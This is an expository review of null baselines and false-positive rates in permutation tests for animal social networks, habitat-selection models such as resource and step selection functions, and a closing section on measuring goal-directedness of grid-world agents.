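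Hartman and colleagues picked five grooming networks from each of the ten simulations and shuffled the groomed partners across all grooming events, with 10,000 permutations per test. All 50 tests gave false positives for preferences, with p below 0.01. If the average false-positive rate across the ten simulations were below 94%, the chance of getting 50 false positives in 50 tests would be less than 5%.

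They then tried tighter limits on the shuffle, with 100,000 permutations per test.

| Partners shuffled among | Result for bats without preferences |
| --- | --- |
| All grooming events | Preferences reported in all 50 tests |
| Events on the same day in the same roost | Preferences still reported, with a smaller gap between observed and shuffled values |
| Events in the same hour in the same cluster | Preferences still reported, with a smaller gap again |

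Hartman and colleagues repeated each of the two constrained tests 100 times, but they reshuffled the same data, which makes the p-value more precise without adding new colonies. These tests therefore show that a test can fail even under tight constraints, but the 50 unconstrained tests are better evidence of how often a test fails.

The strictest test fails because bats tend to stay with the partner they are already grooming, which Hartman and colleagues call *byproduct partner fidelity*. Suppose two bats, A and B, each groom four times in an hour. A happens to start with C, B starts with D, and each stays with its first partner. Shuffling the partners across the eight grooming events can divide them between A and B in 70 equally likely ways, only two of which give each bat a single partner. The observed hour therefore looks far from random, although neither bat cares whom it grooms. In the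 first section, an agent that often repeated its last door caused the same kind of error, even when the analyst had counted the doors correctly.

To find out which features caused the false positives, Hartman and colleagues simplified the simulation one step at a time and ran the unconstrained test after each step. They first put all the bats in one cluster, which removed the nested movement, and then gave every bat the same tendency to switch partners. The test still gave false positives after both changes. It gave the right answer only after they also made each bat pick a random partner every time it groomed, which removed the partner fidelity.

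They suggest shuffling partners only when a bat switches, so that the null keeps each bat's tendency to stay put. That seems sensible for this simulation, but a field biologist would need records detailed enough to show when bats switched. The new test would also need its own recovery test.

The simulation also shows how a biologist in the field could mistake differences in mobility for differences in sociability. When bats differed in mobility on all three scales, those that switched clusters more often also groomed more partners, and cluster switching was the best predictor of the number of partners. Even when every bat had the same tendency to move, those that happened to move more groomed more partners.

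Hartman and colleagues accept from other studies that real vampire bats have preferences, and the simulation results do not contradict this. The simulated bats had no preferences, so the simulation cannot show how often a test would miss a real preference.

### Females that observers overlook

Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, built a preference into his simulated population by giving females stronger bonds than males. He then deleted a random 20% of the female sightings, as if drab females were easier to miss than ornamented males. This hid the females' stronger bonds. In the remaining data, males had a slightly higher weighted degree than females, by 0.15, and an ordinary regression found no significant difference (p = 0.30).

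A node permutation also missed the planted preference (p = 0.85). It compares the observed gap with gaps centred near zero, so 0.15 is not unusual. The pre-network permutation detected the preference (p < 0.01) because its shuffled networks had the same missing sightings as the real one. In those networks, males scored 0.8 to 1.0 higher than females. The observed gap was only 0.15, so females must have been more sociable than they appeared from their sightings.

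Farine found the same pattern in simulated data from observers who follow one animal at a time, and in simulated GPS tracks. In the GPS simulation, females were five times as likely to step into a neighbouring cell that held another animal as into an empty one. He shuffled the tracks by putting each animal's days in random order, which leaves its home range unchanged but alters which animals it meets.

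For false positives, Farine cited a simulation he and Whitehead had run earlier, in which the sexes were equally sociable but observers missed 20% of the female sightings. An ordinary regression produced a false difference between the sexes, but a pre-network permutation test did not. Farine concluded that pre-network permutations can reduce both false positives and false negatives, and recommended using them more widely.

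But his results are p-values from individual simulated datasets, which cannot establish an error rate. He also ran a baseline with no sex difference and no missing sightings, and both permutation tests correctly detected no difference. Farine and Carter later ran a similar baseline 500 times, and the pre-network test detected a difference in 38% of runs, so it would pass a single check like his 62% of the time.

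### When animals differ for other reasons

In *Common datastream permutations of animal social network data*, Weiss, Franks and colleagues (2020) measured the error rate over many datasets. Their simulated animals differed in sociability, as some preferred larger groups than others. After generating the sightings, the researchers gave each animal a random number as its trait and tested whether the trait predicted weighted degree. Because the trait was random, it had no real relationship with weighted degree.

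The pre-network permutation indicated a relationship in 43.5% of 200 simulated datasets, compared with 7% for the node permutation. A second simulation, in which some pairs associated more than others, tested whether animals with similar traits associated more. The error rate was 41% for the pre-network permutation and 6% for the node permutation. With 200 datasets, 6% and 7% are both compatible with a true rate of 5%.

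Swapping sightings removes all differences in sociability, including those unrelated to the trait. Animals in the shuffled networks have more similar weighted degrees, so the slopes relating weighted degree to the trait are closer to zero. Weighted degrees vary more in the real network, so its slope can easily be steeper by chance. If the slopes are roughly normal and shuffling halves their spread, a nominal 5% test will give false positives about 33% of the time.

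In both simulations, the pre-network test's false-positive rate rose with the number of sightings per animal. That makes sense, because more sightings reduce the random variation in the shuffled networks but not the real differences between animals. Using the regression's t-value instead of its slope lowered the false-positive rates to 28% and 21%, which are still far too high. Weiss and colleagues argue against fixing the test by standardising the variance, because the null hypothesis would still be that animals associate at random.

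They also stress that the permutation test works as designed. It correctly rejects the hypothesis that these animals associate at random, but it is a mistake to treat that rejection as evidence about the trait.

In *Null models for animal social network analysis and data collected via focal sampling*, Puga-Gonzalez, Sueur and Sosa (2020) compared the two permutations on data from observers who follow one animal at a time. According to Farine and Carter, this study too found that pre-network tests can give many false positives when the network has structure unrelated to the trait.

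The node permutation had low error rates in Weiss and colleagues' simulations, but neither simulation made animals with some trait values harder to see than others. They recognise that field data often have such biases, and suggest correcting the network or adding the sources of bias to the regression before using a node permutation. They did not test either approach in these simulations.

### The double permutation

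Farine and Carter accept that pre-network permutations alone should not be used to test a regression. They propose a *double permutation*, which first corrects each animal's score using the shuffled sightings and then tests the trait with a node permutation.

1. Calculate each animal's weighted degree in the observed network.
2. Shuffle the sightings many times within chosen limits of time and place, and calculate each animal's weighted degree in every shuffled network.
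3. Subtract the median of an animal's shuffled values from its observed value. The result is its *deviation score*.
4. Regress the deviation scores on the trait.
5. Shuffle the traits among the animals many times, repeat the regression each time, and compare the observed slope with the shuffled ones.

Suppose a female and a male both have an observed weighted degree of 5.0. Observers often miss the female, so her median in the shuffled networks is 4.2, while the male's is 5.1. Her deviation score is +0.8 and his is −0.1. She associates more than we would expect from her sightings, although their degrees in the raw network are equal. Step 5 keeps all the variation in deviation scores, which avoids the shrinkage that Weiss and colleagues identified.

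Farine and Carter tested the method in three simulations. In the first, they used group sightings from populations of 5 to 120 animals to test whether a trait predicted sociability. In the second, they followed individual animals and compared the sexes, with 500 runs for each condition. In the third, they tested whether relatives associated more in populations where animals also had friendships for other reasons. The table shows their results for weighted degree in the first two simulations and for edge weight in the third.

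| Simulated animals | Error counted | Node | Pre-network | Double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexes equally sociable and equally visible | False positive | 5.0% | 37.8% | 5.2% |
| Sexes equally sociable, females often missed | False positive | 60.4% | 34.2% | 7.0% |
| Trait draws animals to rich, crowded sites | False positive | 88.4% | 23.9% | 10.8% |
| Friendships unrelated to kinship | False positive | 5.1% | 18.6% | 5.2% |
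| Females more sociable, equally visible | False negative | 1.2% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Females more sociable but often missed | False negative | 37.8% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Friendships stronger among relatives | False negative | 12.5% | 6.2% | 16.5% |

These results explain most of the disagreement. In Farine's 2017 example, females were sociable but observers often missed them. In that condition, the pre-network test misses far fewer real differences than the node permutation. But it also finds a difference in about a third of populations where the sexes are equally sociable, so some of its apparent power comes from rejecting the null hypothesis too readily. Weiss and colleagues studied animals whose traits were unrelated to how visible they were or where they lived. The node permutation works well in that case, but it fails badly when females are harder to see or when the trait affects where animals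 go.

The pre-network test gives too many false positives when animals differ in sociability for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the node permutation gives too many when the trait is linked to visibility or location. Both conditions are probably common in the field, which is the main argument for the double permutation.

The node permutation still had a high false-positive rate in these simulations after the sources of bias were added to the regression, as Weiss and colleagues suggest. When observers often missed females, including the number of sightings raised the rate from 60.4% to 68.2%. For the crowded sites, including the number of sightings and each animal's most common location lowered it from 88.4% to 47.0%. These corrections were simple, and a better model might reduce false positives more. Farine and Carter point out that an animal's use of space is hard to reduce to a single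 location when home ranges overlap.

One of their results is harder to explain. In the first simulation, when animals chose groups at random, the pre-network test still gave a significant effect of the trait in 26% of networks. The rate should have been near 5%, because random choice should make the test's null hypothesis true. Either the simulated networks had some additional structure, or the swaps did not reproduce random choice properly. The double permutation's rate in the same condition was 4.7%.

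The double permutation's false-positive rate for the crowded sites was about twice the nominal 5%, and it was higher for other network measures. It was 33.6% for *eigenvector centrality*, which gives more weight to associations with well-connected animals, and 67.0% for *betweenness*, which measures how often an animal lies on the shortest path between two others. Farine and Carter think these rates are overestimates, because the simulation did not always produce the intended link between location and the network measure.

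When females were more sociable than males and equally visible, the double permutation also missed the difference in betweenness in 86.2% of runs, compared with 8.6% for the node permutation. Farine and Carter suggest that a single extra edge can change betweenness throughout a network, so the shuffled networks give a poor estimate of the betweenness to expect. They recommend the node permutation for betweenness when observation is unbiased, and have no recommendation for when it is biased.

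Whether to correct for space at all depends on the question. A biologist studying social preference wants to remove the effect of crowded feeding sites, but one studying the spread of disease wants to keep it, because animals infect each other there whether or not they like each other's company. For the second purpose, the 88.4% in the table would not be an error rate, since animals with higher trait values really do have more contacts. (The later section on habitat preferences takes up the related problem of deciding which places an animal could have used.)

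### Dependence that shuffling does not remove

A node permutation assumes that, if the trait has no effect, every assignment of traits to animals is equally likely. Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis*, tested a case where this assumption fails. They divided simulated animals at random into two hidden cliques. Pairs in the same clique had an 80% chance of being linked, compared with 40% for other pairs. An animal's trait depended partly on its clique but not on its own connections. If one clique was larger, its members had more links and a different average trait, so the trait was correlated with the number of links.

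The node permutation gave false positives in 13.3% of runs, and ordinary regression did in 13.7%. In a separate simulation without the cliques, both methods had a rate of 5.5%. Biologists had often chosen node permutations because animals in a network are not independent, but here the permutation protected against false positives no better than ordinary regression.

Hart and colleagues also tested data on pairs, using the *quadratic assignment procedure* (QAP), which moves all of an animal's edges together. When some animals had higher values with every partner, QAP handled this simple case with a false-positive rate of 6.4%. When the data depended on cliques of four animals, the rate rose to 19.5%. A regression with a separate term for each animal had a rate of 5.4% on the same data. It also detected 72.5% of the planted effects, compared with 62.5% for QAP.

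The double permutation ends with a node permutation, so hidden cliques would probably be a problem for it too, although Hart and colleagues did not test it. They say nobody knows how common this kind of dependence is in real animal data.

Weiss and colleagues and Hart and colleagues both consider the pre-network permutation valid for its original purpose, testing whether animals associate at random. The vampire bats show that non-random association may be weak evidence of preference. Roosts, clusters and the habit of staying with one partner all shaped their grooming, so a test of random grooming should reject its null hypothesis. That rejection becomes a false positive when the researcher concludes from it that the bats have favourites. A test for preference needs shuffled data that preserve every non-social influence on who meets whom, including short-term habits.

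Researchers still use pre-network tests in this way. In *Aerial drone observations identified a multilevel society in feral horses*, the researchers swapped sightings within sampling periods and zones, and found that edge weights varied more than in the shuffled networks (p = 0.003). They knew about the warning over regressions, which doesn't apply to this use, but their statistic is very similar to the one that failed on the bats. The horses may well have preferred companions, but the p-value alone cannot rule out that some stayed near whichever horses they were already beside. In *A protocol for assessing bias and robustness of social network metrics*, Kaur, Ciuti and colleagues (2024) make a pre-network test the first step in analysing GPS data from deer and other hoofed animals, and advise researchers to discard any network measure that does not differ from the shuffled data.

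Some critics would give up permutation tests for most of these questions. In the preprint *Five misunderstandings in animal social network analysis*, Redhead, Kawam and colleagues, including Weiss, Franks and Hart, note that researchers outside animal behaviour have largely stopped using these tests. Redhead and colleagues recommend models of how the data arose, including the social process and the ways observers miss or misrecord it. Such a model can estimate the size of a preference as well as test for it. Farine and Carter agree that a well-specified model has advantages, but doubt that researchers can easily specify every source of bias in field data. In their simulation, regressions that adjusted for the number of sightings overestimated the real sex difference by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 on average.

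Farine and Carter also describe a check that researchers can run on their own data with any method. The researcher gives each real animal a random trait value, runs the full analysis with the same code, and repeats this many times. The share of significant results estimates the false-positive rate for that network, with its real group sizes and gaps in observation. If the rate is above 5%, the researcher might be able to bring it down to 5% by tightening the significance threshold.

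This check would have exposed the problem that Weiss and colleagues found, since they also used random traits. But it would miss the problem of overlooked females, because a random trait is unrelated to how easily observers see an animal. A node permutation could have a false-positive rate near 5% for random traits and still have a 60% rate for sex. To catch that, the researcher would need to simulate a trait that affects visibility or location but not sociability.

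## Simulated animals with known habitat preferences

When biologists shuffle sightings within a day or a site, they assume that each animal could have been in any of those sightings. Ecologists who study habitat preferences have to defend a similar assumption about where an animal could have gone, because it can determine their result. They usually have a habitat map and the animal's GPS track, but no record of the other places it could have reached.

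### Used and available places

In a *use–availability design*, an ecologist compares the places an animal used with a sample of places it could have used, and interprets the difference as selection. Suppose forest covers 20% of an elk's range, meadow covers the rest, and the elk spends half its time in each. Its *selection ratio* for a habitat is the used share divided by the available share, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for forest and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for meadow. Per hectare, the elk uses forest four times as much as meadow.

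A *resource selection function* (RSF) extends this comparison to several features at once. It gives a place with features x₁ to xₖ the weight

w = exp(β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ),

and the animal's expected use of a place is proportional to its availability times w. The weights work like those on the doors in the first section. Each coefficient β measures selection on the log scale, so an animal that ignores forest has a forest coefficient of 0, and the elk's is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

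Ecologists often estimate the coefficients by logistic regression, coding used locations as 1 and random available points as 0. If 50 of the elk's 100 recorded locations and 200 of 1,000 random points are in forest, the odds ratio is (50 × 800)/(50 × 200) = 4. Using 10,000 random points from the same area would give about the same ratio with less sampling noise, but choosing a different area could change the ratio substantially.

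### An available area of the wrong size

Suppose the elk is confined to a valley that is 60% forest and wanders through it without regard to habitat, so it spends 60% of its time in forest. An ecologist who draws random points from the surrounding region, which is 20% forest, gets an odds ratio of (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.2) = 6. The elk appears to have a sixfold preference for forest, and a longer track would make the ecologist more confident in this false result.

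With two habitats, the error has a simple form. If forest makes up a share a of the area the animal can reach and a share b of the area the ecologist samples, then with unlimited data

estimated β = true β + log[a/(1 − a)] − log[b/(1 − b)].

In this valley the error is log 6 ≈ 1.79 whatever the animal's preference, so an elk with a twofold preference appears to have a twelvefold one. If the ecologist makes the opposite mistake, sampling a forested valley when the elk roams the whole region, an indifferent elk appears to avoid forest by a factor of six.

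Northrup, Hooten and colleagues (2013), in *Practical guidance on characterizing availability in resource selection functions*, studied this error with simulations and GPS data from mule deer. Their simulation code, published as *Supplement 1. R code used in simulations and .R data files* (2016), generates used locations as a *point process*, which scatters points over a map according to a rule. It then fits RSFs with available areas that match or do not match the used sample. One simulation uses real elevations from the Piceance Basin in Colorado, and the other two use artificial landscapes. Because the simulated data are scattered points, they are better suited to testing the choice of available area than the effects of movement.

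Northrup and colleagues found that misjudging the area available to an animal biased the estimates, and that the bias was worse when the landscape was spatially autocorrelated (nearby places resembled each other). Autocorrelation makes the habitat mix in a home range differ more from the mix in the whole region. Suppose a region is 20% forest and a home range covers 100 cells. If each cell is forest or meadow independently of its neighbours, most home ranges are between 12% and 28% forest, so the region's share of forest is a reasonable estimate of the share within the animal's reach. If the habitats instead come in blocks of 25 cells, and the home range covers four independent blocks, 41% of home ranges contain no forest and 18% are at least half forest. Real landscapes are usually closer to the second case.

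Choosing how many random points to use is easier than choosing the area to draw them from. For one mule deer, the published code checks how the coefficients for elevation, distance to roads and slope stabilize as the number of random points grows. An ecologist can add points until the estimates stop changing, but the estimates can still be wrong if the points come from the wrong area.

### A fox that starts from its den

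Even when the outer boundary is right, an animal can reach some places inside it more easily than others. Suppose a fox leaves its den each evening and a GPS collar records its position an hour later. The map has 100 cells, 20 near the den and 80 farther away.

| Distance from den | Forest cells | Meadow cells | Chance that a fox with no habitat preference is there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 12 | 8 | 80% |
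| Far | 8 | 72 | 20% |

The fox without a preference moves near or far with these probabilities, then picks a random cell within that distance. The mistake arises in four steps.

1. The fox ends up near the den on 80% of evenings because an hour is a short time.
2. The near cells are 60% forest and the far cells 10%, so it is in forest on 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of evenings.
3. The ecologist counts 20 forest cells out of 100 and takes 20% as the null baseline.
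4. The odds ratio is (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 4, and the ecologist concludes that the fox has a fourfold preference for forest.

These are the same shares as for the elk at the start of this section, so that elk's fourfold preference could also have resulted from where it started. If the evenings are independent, a binomial test on 40 of them with the null at 20% gives a false positive for 98.1% of foxes with no preference. With the null at 50%, the false-positive rate is 3.8%, and the test detects a planted twofold preference for forest in 53.0% of runs.

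Drawing a smaller area doesn't reliably help. If the ecologist treats only the 20 near cells as available but keeps all the fox's locations, the odds ratio is 0.67 and the fox appears to avoid forest.

Northrup and colleagues recommend checking how much the results depend on the availability sample, and using cross-validation, which tests a fitted model on data held back from the fitting. The first check would expose the problem here, since one area suggests preference and the other avoidance. Cross-validation would catch the error only if it scored where the fox went, not just which habitat it was in. The faulty model with all 100 cells available correctly predicts that the fox will be in forest on 50% of evenings, but it predicts that the fox will be near its den on 35% of evenings, when the real figure is 80%.

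### Comparing steps instead of places

A *step selection function* (SSF) accounts for movement by comparing each observed step only with random steps from the same starting point, as described in *Applications of step-selection functions in ecology and conservation* (Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce, 2014). A step is the straight line between two consecutive recorded positions. Each step is a choice like the one among the four doors, and the analysis combines many such choices, each with its own set of options.

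*An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* (2024), a review, separates the model into two parts. One is the selection function w, which has the same exponential form as before. The other is a *movement kernel*, written Φ, which describes how the animal would move without habitat selection. The probability of a step from y to x is

Φ(x, y) w(x) / Σ Φ(z, y) w(z),

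where the sum runs over every place z that the animal could have gone. On a continuous map the sum becomes an integral, and the kernel usually depends on the turning angle as well as the length of the step. When w is the same everywhere, only the kernel is left, so the kernel is the null baseline. As *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* explains, an RSF treats the whole home range as available throughout the study, while an SSF assumes that the animal can reach only a limited area within one step.

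The ecologist still needs to estimate the kernel, commonly by drawing random steps from the lengths and turning angles of the observed ones. But the observed steps already reflect habitat selection. Suppose the fox gives each forest cell double weight. Most of the forest is near its den, so the fox now stays near the den on 85.3% of evenings instead of 80%. An ecologist who copies the observed distances into the kernel would expect an indifferent fox to be in forest on 52.7% of evenings, when the correct figure is 50%. The null then includes part of the preference, much as a null may have included real friendships when researchers shuffled hyraxes only within groups that already associated often.

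*Accounting for animal movement in estimation of resource selection functions* (Forester, Im and Rathouz, 2009) addressed how to include individual movement in these estimates, and ecologists cite it for the bias that can result from handling movement badly. In 2016, Avgar, Potts, Lewis and Boyce introduced *integrated step selection analysis* (iSSA), which estimates movement and habitat selection together by adding features of the movement, such as step length, to the same regression as the habitat features.

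For the fox with the twofold preference, the joint estimate amounts to comparing habitats at equal distances. Near the den, the fox is in forest on 64% of evenings and in meadow on 21.3%, a ratio of 3. There are 12 forest cells and 8 meadow cells there, a ratio of 1.5, so the weight on forest is 3/1.5 = 2. Far from the den, it is in forest on 2.7% of evenings and in meadow on 12%, a ratio of 0.222. There are 8 forest cells and 72 meadow cells there, a ratio of 0.111, so the weight is again 2. Comparing near meadow with far meadow then gives the effect of distance. The fox is 16 times as likely to be in a given near cell as in a given far cell of the same habitat.

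The table gives the weight that each method would return with unlimited data.

| Planted weight on forest | Evenings in forest | All cells equally available | Kernel copied from observed distances | Movement and selection estimated together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (avoids forest) | 33.3% | 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 1 (no preference) | 50.0% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 8 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 16 | 3.30 | 4 |

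Ignoring distance turns the first fox's avoidance into an apparent preference. Copying the observed distances causes a much smaller error, which makes preferences look weaker than they are. That error disappears when the fox has no preference, because its observed movements are then the same as its movements without selection. The ecologist would therefore miss this bias in a recovery test that used only no-preference foxes, and would need to simulate foxes that have built-in preferences to see it.

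The joint estimate also depends on where the habitats are. If all 20 near cells were forest and all 80 far cells were meadow, no analysis of these evenings could separate a liking for forest from a tendency to stay close to the den. Following the fox for longer would help, because some of its steps would start in places closer to the meadow than to the forest.

### One planted weight on three maps

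Even a perfect analysis can estimate a preference that differs from the one built into the simulation, because a weight on steps and a weight on long-run use are different quantities. For example, an animal might live on a long loop of cells, half forest and half meadow. Each hour it moves to one of the two neighbouring cells, and a forest cell has twice the weight of a meadow cell. The share of time it spends in forest over the long run depends on how the habitats are arranged.

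| Arrangement of the loop | Steps that offer both habitats | Long-run use of forest relative to meadow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One solid block of each habitat | Only those from the borders | About 4 |
| Two forest cells, two meadow cells, repeated | All | 2 |
| Forest and meadow in alternate cells | None | 1 |

In the middle case, every cell has one forest neighbour and one meadow neighbour, so the animal always enters forest with probability 2/3. In the last case, it has to switch habitat on every step, so its preference has no effect.

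In the first case, the animal enters forest from the last meadow cell with probability 2/3 and leaves forest from the last forest cell with probability 1/3. Over a long track, it must cross between any two neighbouring cells equally often in each direction, so the border forest cell gets twice as many visits as the border meadow cell. One cell further in, the animal moves either way with probability 1/2. By the same rule, an inner forest cell gets 4/3 as many visits as the border forest cell, and an inner meadow cell gets 2/3 as many as the border meadow cell. An inner forest cell therefore gets 2 × (4/3)/(2/3) = 4 times as many visits as an inner meadow cell.

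For the same animal, an RSF that treats the whole loop as available would return roughly 4, 2 and 1 on the three loops. An SSF with the correct kernel would return 2 on the first two loops, although it would need a long track on the first because so few steps involve a choice. It could not return an estimate on the third, where no step offers an alternative. If an experimenter sets the step weight to 2 and the RSF returns 4, the discrepancy reflects a difference in how preference is defined, not an error in the RSF.

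### Influences missing from the kernel

The movement kernel has to include everything other than habitat that affects where the animal goes. Step lengths and turning angles often don't capture all of this. For example, an animal that returns to a nest or den will use the habitats along its route whether or not it prefers them.

Suppose the fox, on its way home, repeatedly reaches points where it can step to four cells. One is forest and lies towards the den, and the other three are meadow. The fox has no habitat preference. It steps towards the den half the time and otherwise picks one of the four cells at random, so it enters the forest on 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of these steps. A kernel that leaves out the den predicts 25%, and the analysis returns a fivefold preference for forest. Adding a term for steps towards the den can fix this, provided the track also includes places where the way home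 does not lead into forest.

Memory can have a similar effect. *How Can Overlooking Social Interactions, Space Familiarity or Other “Invisible Landscapes”* describes simulated animals with planted coefficients for habitat, familiar places and recently used places. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with 500 animals for each combination of values. They then fitted an RSF with habitat as its only feature to each animal's track and compared the estimated habitat coefficient with the planted one. This mimics the situation of a field ecologist who has a habitat map but no record of what the animal remembers.

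A small calculation shows how such an analysis could go wrong. Suppose an animal ignores habitat but gives familiar cells three times the weight of unfamiliar ones, and that it knows 60% of the forest cells and 20% of the meadow cells. The average weight of a forest cell is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and that of a meadow cell is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. With habitat as the only feature, the RSF returns a weight of 2.2/1.4 = 1.57 for forest. (If animals can reach only nearby cells at each step, part of any gap between a planted step coefficient and an RSF estimate can also come from the difference in definition.)

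### What the ecologist still has to choose

Critics can fairly object that ecologists see where an elk went but have to decide where it could have gone. The null baseline therefore depends partly on the ecologist's choice, and two careful ecologists could reach opposite conclusions from the same track. This objection seems to me hard to answer for RSFs, because the same indifferent fox appeared to prefer or avoid forest depending on which area was treated as available.

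Step-based methods tie availability to measured movement. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* points out that in an integrated analysis, the ecologist estimates availability along with selection instead of fixing it in advance. This is an improvement because the track contains evidence about how far the animal travels in an hour but very little about where its range ends. The ecologist still has to make several decisions, however.

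The estimated forest weight depends partly on the time between recorded positions. On the loop with two solid blocks, hourly positions give a weight of 2. If the ecologist keeps only positions far enough apart in time that the animal could have reached any part of the loop in between, the whole loop counts as available and the weight rises to about 4, although the animal's behaviour is the same. Batteries and budgets often determine the interval, so two studies may differ because their collars recorded positions at different intervals.

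A step-selection function (SSF) takes the animal's current position as given and models only the choice of the next step. If a fox chose its den because forest surrounded it, but then ignored habitat on its evening walks, the SSF would correctly return a weight of 1 (no preference) for the walks and miss the preference behind the choice of den. To study that choice, the ecologist would have to compare the den with other places where the fox could have settled, and so would again have to decide what area to draw those places from.

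The ecologist also has to decide which parts of movement count as constraint. An animal that crosses forest at half its usual speed leaves twice as many recorded positions per kilometre there, so an RSF would estimate a twofold preference. Integrated analyses can statistically separate habitat's effect on speed from its effect on selection by letting it affect step length as well. The slower pace could still reflect preference, depending on its cause. Slowing down in deep snow is a constraint, but stopping to eat is part of what the ecologist wants to measure, and the positions alone may not distinguish them.

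Integrated analysis makes a recovery test easy to set up. Signer and colleagues note that it produces a complete movement model of an individual animal, with one part describing how the animal would move without habitat selection and another describing what it would select if its movement were unlimited. An ecologist can set the forest coefficient to zero, keep the fitted movement kernel, and simulate animals with no preference for forest on the real map. Running the full analysis on these animals gives a false-positive rate for that map, recording interval and track length. Repeating the test with nonzero coefficients gives the power to detect preferences of those strengths.

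However, any mistake in the kernel carries over to these simulated animals. If the fitted model leaves out foxes' tendency to return to their dens, the simulated foxes will not return to theirs, and the ecologist could measure a false-positive rate of 5% on them but still find a fivefold preference in real foxes that have none. To test for this, the ecologist has to simulate foxes that return to their dens and analyse them with the model that leaves the den out.

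## Grid-world agents with known goals and random policies

In a grid world, the researcher sets the map and the rules of movement, and so knows where the agent could have gone. Researchers who study artificial agents use grid worlds to test whether an agent's behaviour shows that it is pursuing any goal at all, which is a broader question than the ecologist's. Their null baseline is an agent that acts at random. This agent can choose each move at random, follow a fixed policy drawn at random, or pursue a goal drawn at random, and each option gives a different baseline on the same map.

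### Goals as predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a goal than by supposing that it acts uniformly at random. For a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of E_π[ Σₜ ( log m(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/nₜ) ) ].

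π is the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At step t the agent is in situation sₜ, has nₜ actions to choose from, and takes action aₜ. The model m is a guess at how an agent pursuing U would behave. For each level of skill, meaning each average utility that an agent could reach, M_U contains the most random policy or policies that reach it. E_π is the average over the real agent's behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

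For a single choice, m gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected utility. This is similar to the slot-machine learner in the first section. In longer tasks, Q also includes the value of later choices, which are equally noisy. When β = 0 the model is uniform, so the best model never predicts worse than the null and the score is never negative.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

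1. The best model also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so β = log 2 ≈ 0.69.
2. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A uniform guess has a log probability of log(1/2) = −0.69 on every move.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that picks sides at random scores 0. A mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and so does one that moves away from it 80% of the time, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a researcher could mark the second kind of case with a minus sign.

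### Making a planted goal harder to see

The test of the score uses CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In the first experiment, they took a policy that is optimal for this reward and replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. They scored each policy against the true reward, and then against the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy, out of those a small neural network could find.

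| Random actions | Score with the utility known | Score with the utility searched for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the known-utility score is surprisingly low even at 10%, since a fully optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because the planted agents err equally often whether a mistake is minor or sends them off the cliff, whereas the model assigns low probability to serious mistakes. For example, an agent might face two equally common choices, one where a mistake lowers utility by 1 and one where it lowers utility by 10, and err 5% of the time on each. The known-utility score would then be 0.32 per choice, while a search that can treat the two mistakes as equally bad would return 0.49.

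In the second experiment every policy was optimal, but MacDermott and colleagues lengthened the goal region from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score with the utility known | Score with the utility searched for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is larger, more policies do well at reaching it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. This explains most of the fall in the known-utility score, though not the small rise at four squares. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true utility function does. The search therefore recovers a narrower goal than the one the experimenter gave the agent. This result would appear as a success in a table that recorded only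 whether the analysis found some goal.

With one goal square, the search over utility functions gave a score of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. The best score over all utility functions cannot be lower than the score for any one of them, so the search either missed the best function or used a network that could not represent it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound, so it can understate a real goal as well as find a spurious one.

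### Searching for goals in agents that have none

The first experiment stops at 90% random actions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses every action uniformly at random scores exactly zero for every utility function, so searching over more utility functions cannot raise its score. This result assumes that the researcher knows the agent's policy exactly, which is possible in a small simulation. With real agents, the researcher has only a limited record of choices, and the search can fit chance patterns in that record.

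Suppose a mouse picks sides by coin toss 40 times. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded behaviour gives an unbiased estimate of MEG. This is true for any fixed model, but choosing the best β on the same record introduces a small upward bias, raising the average score to about 0.013 per choice. If the researcher reports a goal only when the score exceeds 0.06, 3.8% of coin-tossing mice are false positives, and the test detects 98% of mice that go to the cheese 80% of the time.

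Now suppose the 40 choices come from ten places, four from each, and the utility function can value the outcomes in each place separately. The coin-tossing mouse's average score rises to 0.15 per choice, close to the 0.19 of the mouse that likes cheese. A researcher who searches over utility functions this flexible needs to run the same search on simulated random agents, with the same number of choices, to learn what score to expect from chance.

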